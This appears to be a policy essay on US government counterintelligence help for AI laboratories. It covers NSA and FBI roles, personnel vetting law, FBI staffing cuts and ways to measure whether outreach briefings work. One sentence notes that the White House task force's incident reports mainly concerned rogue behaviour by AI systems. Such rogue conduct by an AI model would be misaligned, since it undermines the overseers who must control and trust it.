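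The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center, which it has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. On the center's page, the agency defines the work as protecting training data, models and their abilities from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". Specialists there could probably tell an AI lab a lot about how hackers steal model weights, but they would have to ask colleagues elsewhere how to interview an engineer who shows possible signs of foreign recruitment, such as suddenly paying off a large debt.

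The last item on Trump's list may be the most useful to a small company. The NSA offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has a Pentagon contract or holds non-public Pentagon information. Under section 4(c), the agency could offer similar services to AI companies that have neither. The 40-person startup that sells to hospitals would first have to persuade officials that its models were among the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies". Even then, free cybersecurity would do little about the consultant in Singapore.

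### What existed by the deadline

The NSA was already seeking partnerships with AI companies in 2024. The Washington Times (2024) expected these to resemble its work with cybersecurity firms against foreign hackers. On 27 August 2026, five weeks before the deadline, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that many conversations were under way, especially with the companies that build the most capable models. He did not name the companies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He spoke mostly about the access the NSA wanted to their models.

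On 29 September, four days before the deadline, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This agreement is separate from the partnerships. A company that signed it has not necessarily accepted any help against foreign spies.

The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That body might write common rules for vetting staff. The Force began work in mid-October with a new 120-day timetable and told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan,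 2026). These incidents were mainly rogue behaviour by AI systems, not strange approaches to engineers.

The best public evidence that partnerships exist is the NSA's statement of 8 December that it was collaborating with AI laboratories against foreign threats to their technology and people. The NSA was responding to a Reuters report that it was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, and that the laboratories had paused such work under pressure from the agency. The NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology". It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

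In its statement, the NSA did not name any companies or say when the collaboration began or whether anyone had helped to vet employees. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of partners would reveal which companies had not joined, and a foreign service might target those first. But the agencies could publish the number of partnerships and the kinds of help given without exposing anyone.

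Other details may stay secret for longer. Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, due by 3 September, which could contain instructions about the partnerships. Congress may also find it harder to get information from the companies. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A laboratory that sells models to the Pentagon might therefore have to check with the White House before telling a committee how the NSA had helped it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the June memorandum, appears on a page that also summarises the November order.

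### What help with vetting can mean in law

Trump did not define "assisting with personnel vetting", and the phrase could cover anything from a leaflet to a full background investigation. The table lists four possibilities.

| Kind of help | What officials would do | Main legal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggest checks and explain how applicants fake an identity | None beyond ordinary employment law |
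| Criminal record check | Compare fingerprints with the FBI's files | A law that authorises the check for that kind of job |
| Search of intelligence records | Look for links between a person and a foreign service | A lawful government purpose, and usually the person's written consent before officials share the result |
| Security clearance | Investigate the person's background, finances and foreign contacts | A government sponsor and a job that requires classified information |

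Agencies can give advice immediately, and much of it already exists. The other kinds of help require legal authority that section 4(c) doesn't supply, because a president can't change a statute by memorandum. For example, Congress has required FBI record checks for people with unescorted access to nuclear power plants. It could require the same checks for people who can copy the weights of the most capable models, but the memorandum alone doesn't give AI companies access to FBI records.

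A criminal record check would also miss most of the people a laboratory worries about. Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan had both worked at other American technology companies. A foreign service that plants someone will probably choose a person with a clean record.

Intelligence records would be more useful. If a laboratory wanted to hire an engineer from abroad, and the CIA knew that the engineer's last employer was a front for a foreign army, a one-word warning could prevent a serious theft. But the same limits on disclosure that applied to Nvidia would apply here, and laboratories would soon treat even silence as a warning. If officials answered "no concerns" for 95 applicants and "no comment" for five, the laboratory would reject the five. One of them might be a foreign agent, while another might share a name with somebody in an old report. American law gives applicants the right to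 see a commercial background report before an employer rejects them because of it, but Trump created no equivalent right for applicants rejected because of secret intelligence records.

The employer would also take a legal risk, because a company that volunteers for a check probably can't rely on the national security exception in federal discrimination law. If the checks led it to reject mostly Chinese or Iranian applicants, it might have to defend those rejections in court without being able to show the judge the reasons for them.

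A clearance is the most thorough form of vetting, but its purpose is to decide who may see government secrets. Agencies are supposed to grant as few clearances as they need, so they can't properly clear an engineer just for looking after valuable commercial weights. They could share classified threat reports with a laboratory and clear the few people who have to read them, but those would mostly be executives and security staff, a small part of the group that can access the weights.

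The most practical help might be verifying applicants' identities. Anthropic told investors that applicants using false identities had targeted it, and the government is well placed to detect them because it issues passports, visas and Social Security numbers. Employers can already use E-Verify, a federal system, to check whether a new recruit is allowed to work in the United States, but an impostor with a real person's details may pass that check. A service that also compared the applicant's face with the government's photograph of the real person would catch more impostors without anyone needing to open an intelligence file.

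### The clearer assignment for quantum research

Executive orders issued before the July hearing directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect American quantum research from foreign spying, according to Defense One, which found no equivalent framework for AI.

The practical difference is who has to answer for a failure. If a foreign agent steals a quantum design, a congressional committee can ask the FBI director what he did about the task the president gave him. After a theft of model weights, four officials can each point to the other three, and the FBI director can correctly say that section 4(c) did not give him the job. Trump told the agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", so two of them could still call the same laboratory while none calls its supplier.

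Quantum research is probably easier to organise because the field is smaller and much of the work happens in universities and government laboratories that officials already know. The quantum orders assign responsibility clearly, but they are too new to show much about whether they work. Trump could still make responsibility as clear for AI by adding the FBI director to section 4(c) and making one agency responsible for each company. Changing the order would cost nothing in itself, but the FBI would need agents to do the work.

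### The strike force and the new task force

The Justice and Commerce departments created a joint team, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, in early 2023, under President Biden, to stop hostile states from acquiring advanced American technology. By the end of 2024 it had brought 25 criminal cases. The Trump administration recently disbanded it, according to six people who spoke to The New York Times, whose report IANS summarised.

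Many of the strike force's cases were about smuggling, but two of the first five that the Justice Department announced, in May 2023, were against software engineers in California accused of taking their employers' code. One of them, a former Apple engineer, had flown to China in 2018 on the night agents searched his home, so charging him five years later did not bring him to court. The department also said the strike force had coordinated the case against Ding.

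The 25 cases show that the strike force was active, but not how much theft it prevented. The FBI, the prosecutors and the export investigators kept their powers after it closed, but they lost a standing reason to work together. Working together is useful when an engineer's theft of files may break both trade secret law and export rules. There is no comparable public count of cases for 2025 and 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether prosecutions fell.

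On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), it will oversee prosecutions and civil cases involving AI and be the department's usual point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force at the White House. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the task force will also absorb the unit that sues states over their AI laws.

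The department set up the new group to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others, whereas the strike force went after people who took technology out of the country. The two jobs overlap when a foreign state steals a model to misuse it. But the new group's lawyers also have to fight California over its AI rules, so they may have little time for cases such as an engineer with a suspicious second job. The group could still prove a good replacement, and the number of theft cases it brings in its first two years would be a fair test.

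### How many spy hunters the FBI has left

In October 2026 NPR reported that the FBI's counterintelligence squads were severely understaffed, and that in some offices they were down by as much as 50 percent (Lucas, 2026, *FBI counterintelligence squads are now severely understaffed, as threats only grow*). A broader claim, which the FBI denies, is that many squads have only 50 to 60 percent of their posts filled.

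The two versions differ because "as much as 50 percent in some offices" describes the worst cases, while the other figure describes many squads. The FBI does not publish the size of its squads, so nobody outside the bureau can check either one. The national average might be much better than the worst office, but that would matter little to AI companies if the worst office were San Francisco. There is no separate public figure for that office.

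The FBI's denial and its agents' complaints could also both be accurate. In a letter published by his office, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited press reports that counterintelligence specialists were working immigration cases in rotation. An agent on such a rotation still holds a counterintelligence post, so a squad can be fully staffed on paper while some of its agents are unavailable to help a startup. Counting the hours agents spend countering foreign spying would do more to resolve the disagreement than counting posts.

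Other evidence also suggests that counterintelligence has lost staff. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, attributed the shortages to the priority that Trump and Patel give to violent crime and immigration. Former senior agents made the same criticism to Marcus in *‘Patel needs to wake up’*, which says the administration has moved thousands of agents to immigration cases. Two people told Rabinowitz of CNN that Patel also fired a dozen agents and staff from a Washington unit that watches for Iranian threats, days before a major American military operation in Iran. Those fired had worked on the investigation into classified documents at Trump's Florida home. Some of these sources are anonymous, and the former agents may have grievances, but their accounts describe the same shift.

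If a squad loses half its agents, supervisors will probably protect open investigations, which have court deadlines and suspects who may flee. Talks to companies, routine calls to security managers and initial checks of odd reports are easier to postpone. AI companies without defence contracts depend on that work, so they may notice a shortage of agents well before the number of arrests falls.

### The July hearing and the White House's answer

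On 21 July 2026, less than seven weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, four former officials and security experts appeared before the House Intelligence Committee. They broadly argued that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology and should put more resources into protecting AI companies.

H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed the fight against terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, which drew people away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. If he is right, the government is repeating that mistake by moving agents to immigration work, because specialists take years to train and a foreign service can keep recruiting while they are on other duties.

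Frank Cilluffo, who served under President George W. Bush, wanted a more basic change. He argued that government no longer holds all the important secrets, so counterintelligence can't consist mainly of spies watching other spies. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, said many American states were also poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said AI would itself change how agencies detect human spies. Laboratories could therefore help the agencies as well as receive their protection. On a separate issue, Buchanan criticised the administration for easing controls on chip exports to China.

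The witnesses had served presidents of both parties, so their criticism wasn't simply partisan. But none of them was still in government, and Defense One's account of the hearing gives no figures for attempted recruitment or for agents assigned to AI companies. They also spoke before half of the 120 days had passed, so they could not have judged the partnerships.

In December, when The New York Times asked about the strike force, a White House official said the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology from foreign adversaries. The claim has some merit, since the government was still acting on the problem in 2026. That year the authorities seized 13 suspected recruitment websites, arrested Alfozan within days of OpenAI's discovery and imposed sanctions on companies connected with Ding.

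But those actions don't address the witnesses' main complaint. Most came after a company or an agency had already found something. The witnesses were asking whether enough people were looking for spies, and the official gave no staffing figures.

### Whether the help should stay voluntary

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised that choice when the White House presented the September accord, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The executive order of 2 June also relies on voluntary cooperation and rules out compulsory licences for new models. Morgan Lewis' *Executive order promotes public private cooperation on AI innovation and security* (2026) advises companies that the order makes insider-risk controls more important, but it doesn't describe a duty to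 adopt any.

The best argument for this approach is that counterintelligence depends on people volunteering information, such as an engineer reporting a strange dinner invitation. If every laboratory had to submit its staff to federal vetting, the government would know more about foreign engineers' finances, but those engineers might leave or keep quiet about who had approached them. Strict security rules could also limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market, as the research institute RAND has warned.

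The same RAND study raises doubts about whether companies will do enough on their own, because they compete and their security practices vary. A laboratory that spends three months improving its security falls three months behind its rivals. It also pays the full cost of protecting its weights but suffers only part of the harm if they are stolen, since a hostile state could use the model against people who aren't the company's customers. Voluntary help tends to reach companies that already take the problem seriously, while a careless company can decline it and remain the easiest to steal from.

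Companies that sell to the government may also not be entirely "willing" to accept its help. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes the memorandum as a mixture of contracts, security partnerships and penalties. Section 4(c) does not state that a company will lose contracts if it refuses help with vetting. But the Pentagon has already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic has sued. The company might understandably hesitate to give the same department a list of the people who can access its model weights. Nguyen's co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum's main weakness is that people may doubt the administration will carry it out as written.

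Compulsory vetting may come first in cryptography. The NSA has been considering a rule that would require government-issued clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to the Reuters report *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026). The agency might also demand to see any significant finding first. There is a reasonable case for strict rules here, because a single discovery could expose the communications of governments and banks. But the rule would have a serious drawback, since clearances normally go only to US citizens and a laboratory would have to take its foreign researchers off the work, however trustworthy they were. The same rule would be hard to justify for all chatbot developers.

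Keeping the help voluntary and putting the binding duties on the government would be better for most companies. Congress could require the four officials to name one agency as each partner's main contact, say who qualifies for vetting help, and publish how many companies have received it. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law and fund them, although he doesn't mention vetting. Publishing the terms would help small companies most, because a 40-person startup has to rely on what the government publishes, while large laboratories can ask their contacts in Washington what is on offer. Representative Lori Trahan complained about secrecy in the government's separate plans for testing models, arguing that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

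## Measuring whether counterintelligence outreach works

If the agencies published how many companies they had helped, outsiders would learn how busy they were, but not whether fewer secrets were leaving AI laboratories. An agency that wanted to know whether its briefings on fake recruiters worked would have to keep four things apart:

- **activity:** how many briefings it gave, and to whom;
- **behaviour:** what share of the staff who were approached refused or reported it;
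- **results:** how many thefts failed that would otherwise have succeeded;
- **cost:** what the agency and the companies spent, including staff time.

Outreach activity is the easiest to count, but people may attend a briefing and then do nothing differently. Results are the hardest to measure, because someone has to judge what would have happened without the briefing.

### What the agencies publish

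| | Activity | Behaviour | Results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Occasional totals, such as 7,500 talks in a year | No reporting rate | Arrests and convictions, not tied to outreach | No separate figure for outreach |
| Counterintelligence Center | Bulletins and films | No figures | No figures | No separate figure for outreach |
| NPSA | Guidance, and the number of security reviews on offer | Companies' promises to act after a pilot | No figures | The £2,500 subsidy for each review |

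The FBI's convictions are results of its investigations, but they don't show how many of those investigations began with an employee who had heard an outreach talk. Officials also cite the number of cases opened. Redding, an official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), said that the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, according to Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. That comes to about 730 a year, but it measures activity rather than results, and many cases end without a charge.

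The Counterintelligence Center's parent office, ODNI, describes the national counterintelligence strategy as a framework for "strategic planning, resourcing, and evaluation". But its public list of bulletins gives only titles and dates, and doesn't show whether any startup changed its hiring checks after reading one.

NPSA could most easily do better, by publishing what the six-month follow-ups to its subsidised reviews have found.

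### What auditors have found

When GAO examined the FBI's uneven relationships with universities in 2026, FBI officials said that universities may not want to be seen as "turning over" their students. AI companies may also not want to be seen as turning over their engineers.

The FBI reorganised its university outreach twice in five years. *Universities Warned FBI Its Academic Outreach Reorganization Was Undermining Security* (2026), an article on the little-known website Bureaucracy Times, reports that the Bureau disbanded its board of university leaders in 2018 and replaced it with a liaison office at headquarters. In 2023 it ended that programme and moved the liaison job to the counterintelligence division. In May 2024, four university associations asked the FBI's director to reverse the move. Each of the 56 field offices kept an academic coordinator, but GAO found no plan for strengthening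 the relationships with universities, and the FBI agreed to write one.

The universities may have been right that the change did harm, or they may only have missed having a convenient contact in Washington. If the FBI had recorded how many tips universities sent before and after 2023, it would have had some evidence of which was true. AI startups have no comparable group of associations to complain for them, so a similar change in outreach to them could go unnoticed.

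Other audits found that the FBI lacked goals and reliable data. In 2024 GAO told the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to set strategies and goals for sharing information about domestic extremism with social media and gaming companies. The threat is different, but without goals an agency can't tell whether its work with companies is succeeding. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the FBI's records of warnings to hacking victims were incomplete and unreliable, so the FBI couldn't tell whether it had warned everyone it should have.

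The FBI also relies on its own staff to admit when they break the rules for assessments, its lowest level of inquiry. The Bureau told GAO that this probably produces an undercount, but it had not checked whether other tools would find more breaches, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using 'assessment' authority* (2026). Engineers at a startup surely under-report too, since even trained FBI staff probably do.

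The best cost figures are for cleared firms. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA spent over $160 million and used more than 470 staff to supervise them in fiscal 2025. DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews, covering roughly one in three of the 13,000 or so facilities it oversees, and documented 815 violations. The spending works out to about $35,000 per review, but this overstates the cost of a review because the money also pays for other supervision. No agency has published this much about its work with uncleared AI companies.

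A British parliamentary committee called the resources for countering China "completely inadequate", which was a judgement about effort rather than results. In 2019, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the Cabinet Office had launched a related £1.3 billion cybersecurity programme without a business case, and that the government did not know whether the programme would meet its goals.

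### Twice as many reports

Suppose AI companies in one region send the FBI 200 reports of suspicious approaches in one year. Agents then brief the companies, and the next year 400 reports arrive. The number of reports depends on two things:

reports = approaches × share reported

The FBI sees only the number on the left, and several combinations produce 400.

| | Approaches | Share reported | Reports |
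|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the briefings | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Spying doubles | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
| Reporting doubles | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Spying halves, reporting quadruples | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

An official could cite the same 400 reports as evidence that the threat had doubled or that the briefings had worked, and could use either argument to request more money. The FBI's 2015 claim that cases had risen 53 percent was ambiguous in the same way.

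The FBI could tell these explanations apart if it learned of some approaches from a source other than the staff who were approached. Suppose a defector brings a list of 50 people at these companies whom a foreign service approached in the first year, and the FBI's files show that five of them had reported the approach. The reporting rate is then about 10 percent, so 200 reports would mean about 200 ÷ 0.10 = 2,000 approaches. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some fish, putting them back and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

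Because five is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent by chance alone, which would mean between about 900 and 6,000 approaches. Even a rough range would be more informative than the figure of 200 alone, and the FBI could repeat the exercise after the briefings.

The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that staff were as likely to report the approaches on the list as any others. If the FBI had built the list partly by following up staff reports, it would include too many people who had reported, and the estimate of 2,000 would be too low. If the defector remembered mainly the people who took the money, the list would include too few people who had reported, and the estimate would be too high. Differences in recruiters' skill also make the estimate too low, because staff and the FBI's sources both tend to notice clumsy recruiters and miss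 skilful ones.

The reports have to be genuine as well. If 100 of the 200 concern ordinary salespeople, the same reporting rate implies only 1,000 approaches.

Investigators may already be able to build such a list. If they obtained the operators' emails or the job platforms' records when they seized the 13 suspected recruitment websites in June 2026, they could see who had answered the advertisements and check what share of them had told an employer or the FBI. That share would cover only people who replied, and they may be less suspicious than those who ignored the advertisements.

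### Fewer reports from cleared firms, more incidents

Cleared firms must report suspicious contacts, so DCSA has much better figures than anyone has for AI companies. Reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to over 22,000 in the agency's 2026 report, which covers fiscal 2025, according to IANS. But the agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, up from over 2,700 in its previous report.

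One explanation is that firms' security officers stopped forwarding obvious spam, which could have cut 10,000 reports without losing any real approaches. This would explain why the share of reports that became incidents rose from about 8 to 13 percent.

Staff may also have become less willing to report while foreign services tried harder. Suppose staff reported 30 percent of real approaches in the earlier year, and analysts recognised every reported approach. Then 2,700 incidents would mean 9,000 approaches. If the reporting rate later fell to 20 percent, 2,900 incidents would mean 14,500 approaches, a rise of more than 60 percent. If it rose to 40 percent, they would mean 7,250, a fall of about a fifth. The small rise in incidents is therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in approaches.

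The change may also have happened inside DCSA. With 10,000 fewer reports to read, analysts could spend longer on each one and may have recognised approaches they would have missed before. They may also have changed how they sort or combine reports.

The simplest explanation for the drop is that firms sent fewer irrelevant reports, since this requires no change in what foreign services did. Assuming so would be risky, because this explanation is also the most flattering to the agency and the firms. DCSA could test it by having a fresh team examine a random 1,000 of the 19,000 or so reports that analysts set aside. If 2 percent turned out to be real approaches, the agency would have missed about 380 in total. DCSA could also publish how many facilities reported nothing all year. A drop spread across all firms would suggest better filtering, while a jump in the number of firms reporting nothing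 would be more worrying.

Older figures don't settle the matter, partly because the agency's definitions have changed.

| Fiscal year | Reports received | Incidents identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nearly 50,000 | 6,026 |
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" |
| 2024 | About 32,000 | Over 2,700 |
| 2025 | Over 22,000 | About 2,900 |

The 2018 figures come from DCSA's annual threat report, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, and the 2021 figures from HSToday, a trade publication. In 2018 analysts counted a report if there was at least an even chance that it described an attempt to get secrets or compromise an employee. By fiscal 2021 DCSA was counting only attempts that were at least "likely". The stricter test may therefore explain some of the fall from 6,026 incidents.

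Officials have also used looser categories in public. DCSA's director, David Cattler, said in August 2025 that the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 of the previous year's 32,000 reports serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Redding put the usual number of credible reports at 4,000 or 5,000. Neither figure matches the 2,700 in the published report. The officials may have been counting different things, so any apparent trend across their numbers might not be real.

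Percentages can also mislead, because a category's share of reports can rise while its count falls. DCSA (2026) announced in January that foreign entities had shifted towards "human-focused tactics", with unsolicited résumés making up 28 percent of reported attempts, up from 15 percent in fiscal 2018. But total reports fell from 6,026 to 2,700, so the number involving résumés fell from about 900 to about 760. The larger share is still a good reason to train recruiting staff, but it doesn't show that more spies are applying for jobs.

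The agency used the same announcement to launch a campaign encouraging more reports. The latest figures cover fiscal 2025, which had ended the previous September, so the campaign can't have affected them. If reports rise in the next figures, DCSA will face the same ambiguity as the FBI would with the hypothetical 400.

DCSA has long warned readers about this. In the 2018 report, it called each suspicious contact report partly a success for the firm that sent it, and said it could not estimate how much foreign activity goes unnoticed or unreported. The figures also leave out uncleared AI companies, whose staff probably report a smaller share of approaches.

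### Experiments with phishing, keys and questionnaires

Researchers have tested security training most thoroughly against phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. The researchers send the fake emails themselves, so they know exactly how many approaches took place.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California San Diego's health system. The researchers assigned more than 19,500 employees to several kinds of training or to none, then sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Anyone in a training group who fell for an email immediately saw a lesson. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the untrained employees. Employees who had recently taken the annual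 security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and may already have been more careful.

Training did even worse in an earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), in which more than 14,000 employees of one company received simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Lessons shown to employees after they fell for an email did not make them more resistant and sometimes made them more susceptible. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that such training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat. Employees rarely read the content, and rewards did not improve their behaviour.

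Reporting worked much better. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. One alert employee could therefore protect colleagues who would have clicked. Employees kept reporting over long periods, and the company could handle the workload.

Fewer experiments have tested how well people resist a stranger's requests in conversation. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullée and colleagues sent people to the offices of 118 university employees in the Netherlands to ask for their office keys. Of the half who had received a warning about such tricks beforehand, 37 percent handed over their keys, compared with 62.5 percent of the rest. The effect was large but may not last. In a later telephone experiment by the same group, a warning helped after one week but not after two.

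A study closer to elicitation found no benefit from warnings. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, used a questionnaire to ask shoppers in a Dutch town for their email address and part of their bank account number. About 79 percent gave the email address and 44 percent gave the account digits. Shoppers who had first read a warning disclosed just as much.

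None of these experiments tested a fake recruiter who pays for harmless reports and asks for something secret a month later. A phishing email succeeds in seconds, while someone is busy. An engineer dealing with a recruiter has weeks to remember a briefing and ask a colleague for advice, so training might help more. But the engineer has reasons to carry on, such as the fee or a friendship, whereas a hospital employee gains nothing by clicking on a bad link.

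The finding on reporting probably transfers best. Recruiters often use the same profile or consultancy to approach many people, as phishers reuse an email, so one report can expose all of those approaches. The finding transfers less well to a 40-person startup, where the recruiter may approach only one engineer. The FBI would have to match reports across startups, which it can do only if they report to it.

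The findings on lessons give reason to doubt the value of an annual film. Short reminders before a conference or during layoffs may work better, because they would reach people when recruiters are most likely to approach.

### A trial with 60 startups

An agency could test its briefings in about a year. Suppose 60 AI startups of around 40 people each agree to take part. A lottery assigns 30 of them to get an FBI briefing in the first month and the other 30 to get it in the seventh. The delay does little harm, since every startup is eventually briefed and agents couldn't visit them all at once anyway.

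In the fourth month, a university team sends simulated approaches to ten people at each startup, or 600 in all. A made-up consultancy offers a fee for an hour's conversation about AI. If the employee agrees, the consultant asks general questions and then requests an internal document. Before the employee can send anything, the team ends the exercise and explains it.

If 10 percent of employees report the approach without a briefing and 20 percent report it after one, the team should get about 30 reports from the 300 people at startups still waiting for a briefing and about 60 from the 300 at startups that have had one. The team could probably detect a difference that large in a trial with 600 people, even if colleagues at the same startup influence one another. It could easily miss a much smaller effect.

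In the tenth month the team approaches ten different people at each startup. One group heard the briefing nine months earlier and the other three months earlier, so the team can see how quickly the effect fades.

The researchers should publish their outcomes before the first message goes out. Otherwise, an agency with disappointing results could pick whichever figure had improved. The main outcome would be the share of simulated approaches that staff report to their company within a week. The team should also record:

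- how many people agree to the paid conversation, and how many stay in contact after the request for a document;
- whether the company passes the report to the FBI, and how long the FBI takes to reply;
- how many genuine recruiters, customers or researchers staff turn away or report;
- whether employees, especially those born abroad, trust their employer less afterwards, according to an anonymous survey;
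- how many hours the FBI and the startups spend.

DiMolfetta reported a complaint that help from military investigators was one-sided. Measuring how long the FBI takes to reply would show whether the complaint also applies to the Bureau.

Consent is the hardest part, because the startups' founders can't consent for their staff. Employees should hear at the start that a test approach may come during the year, and be able to opt out without their employer knowing. The warning will make some of them more suspicious and lead them to report more, but this applies equally to both groups, so the comparison between them is still fair. The university should never tell a company who failed. The tests should not involve romance, threats or relatives abroad, because these could frighten people who have faced the real thing. This means the trial can't measure how staff respond to coercion.

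The FBI should not send the test approaches itself. An engineer from Iran who learned that the friendly consultant was working for federal agents might never report a real approach to the Bureau. The researchers would also need permission from LinkedIn or any other site they used, since networking sites normally ban fake profiles.

The trial would give the agencies their first real measure of how much agent time each extra report takes. Suppose each briefing takes an agent one day, and each startup receives one real approach a year. Raising the reporting rate from 10 to 20 percent would then produce one extra report for every ten startups, or one for every ten days of agents' time. That would be worthwhile if the report exposed a consultancy that was approaching 50 companies, but not if it named one the FBI already knew about.

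British officials could run a simpler version with the security reviews that NPSA helps to provide. If more eligible companies apply than there are grants, Innovate UK could choose among them by lottery. It already follows up with the winners after six months, and it could ask the companies that lost the lottery the same questions then.

Neither trial would show how many thefts the help prevented, because thefts of model weights are too rare and too hard to detect for a meaningful count among 60 startups. Higher reporting would be good evidence that a briefing had changed behaviour, but agencies would still have to follow up the real reports to find out how useful that change was.

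### What has to stay secret

Intelligence agencies often reply that they can't describe their best results. They have a point, because announcing a foiled recruitment can expose a source, just as warning an employer can. A count of public successes will therefore always be too low.

But the same secrecy would also hide a lack of successes, and protecting sources justifies withholding much less than the agencies do. Publishing the number of briefings, their cost and the share of staff who report a simulated approach would not expose a source. A foreign service might like to know that, say, only one engineer in ten reports a strange call, but it probably knows the rough figure already from its own attempts.

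Auditors with security clearances can examine the rest. In August 2025, GAO gave officials a sensitive report on how state and local police use the FBI's terrorist watchlist, and the next January it released a public version, *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026). The auditors removed the data on encounters and the FBI's instructions to police but kept their recommendations, according to HSToday's *FBI Should Improve Guidance for State and Local Use of Terrorist Watchlist*. One recommendation was that the FBI find out how consistently police report encounters with people on the list. Auditors of company outreach would likewise need to find out how consistently companies report suspicious approaches.

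Auditors could ask the FBI for every case from the past three years in which it believes outreach stopped a theft. They could then check the files to see whether an employee or company had reported the approach, whether that person or company had been briefed beforehand, and whether anyone had actually been trying to steal something. Without naming a company, country or year, the auditors could report publicly, for example, that the FBI had claimed 40 successes and the files supported 25 of them. They could also publish the cost of the outreach and a range for the reporting rate. If the total number of claims was too sensitive, they could publish only the share that the files supported.
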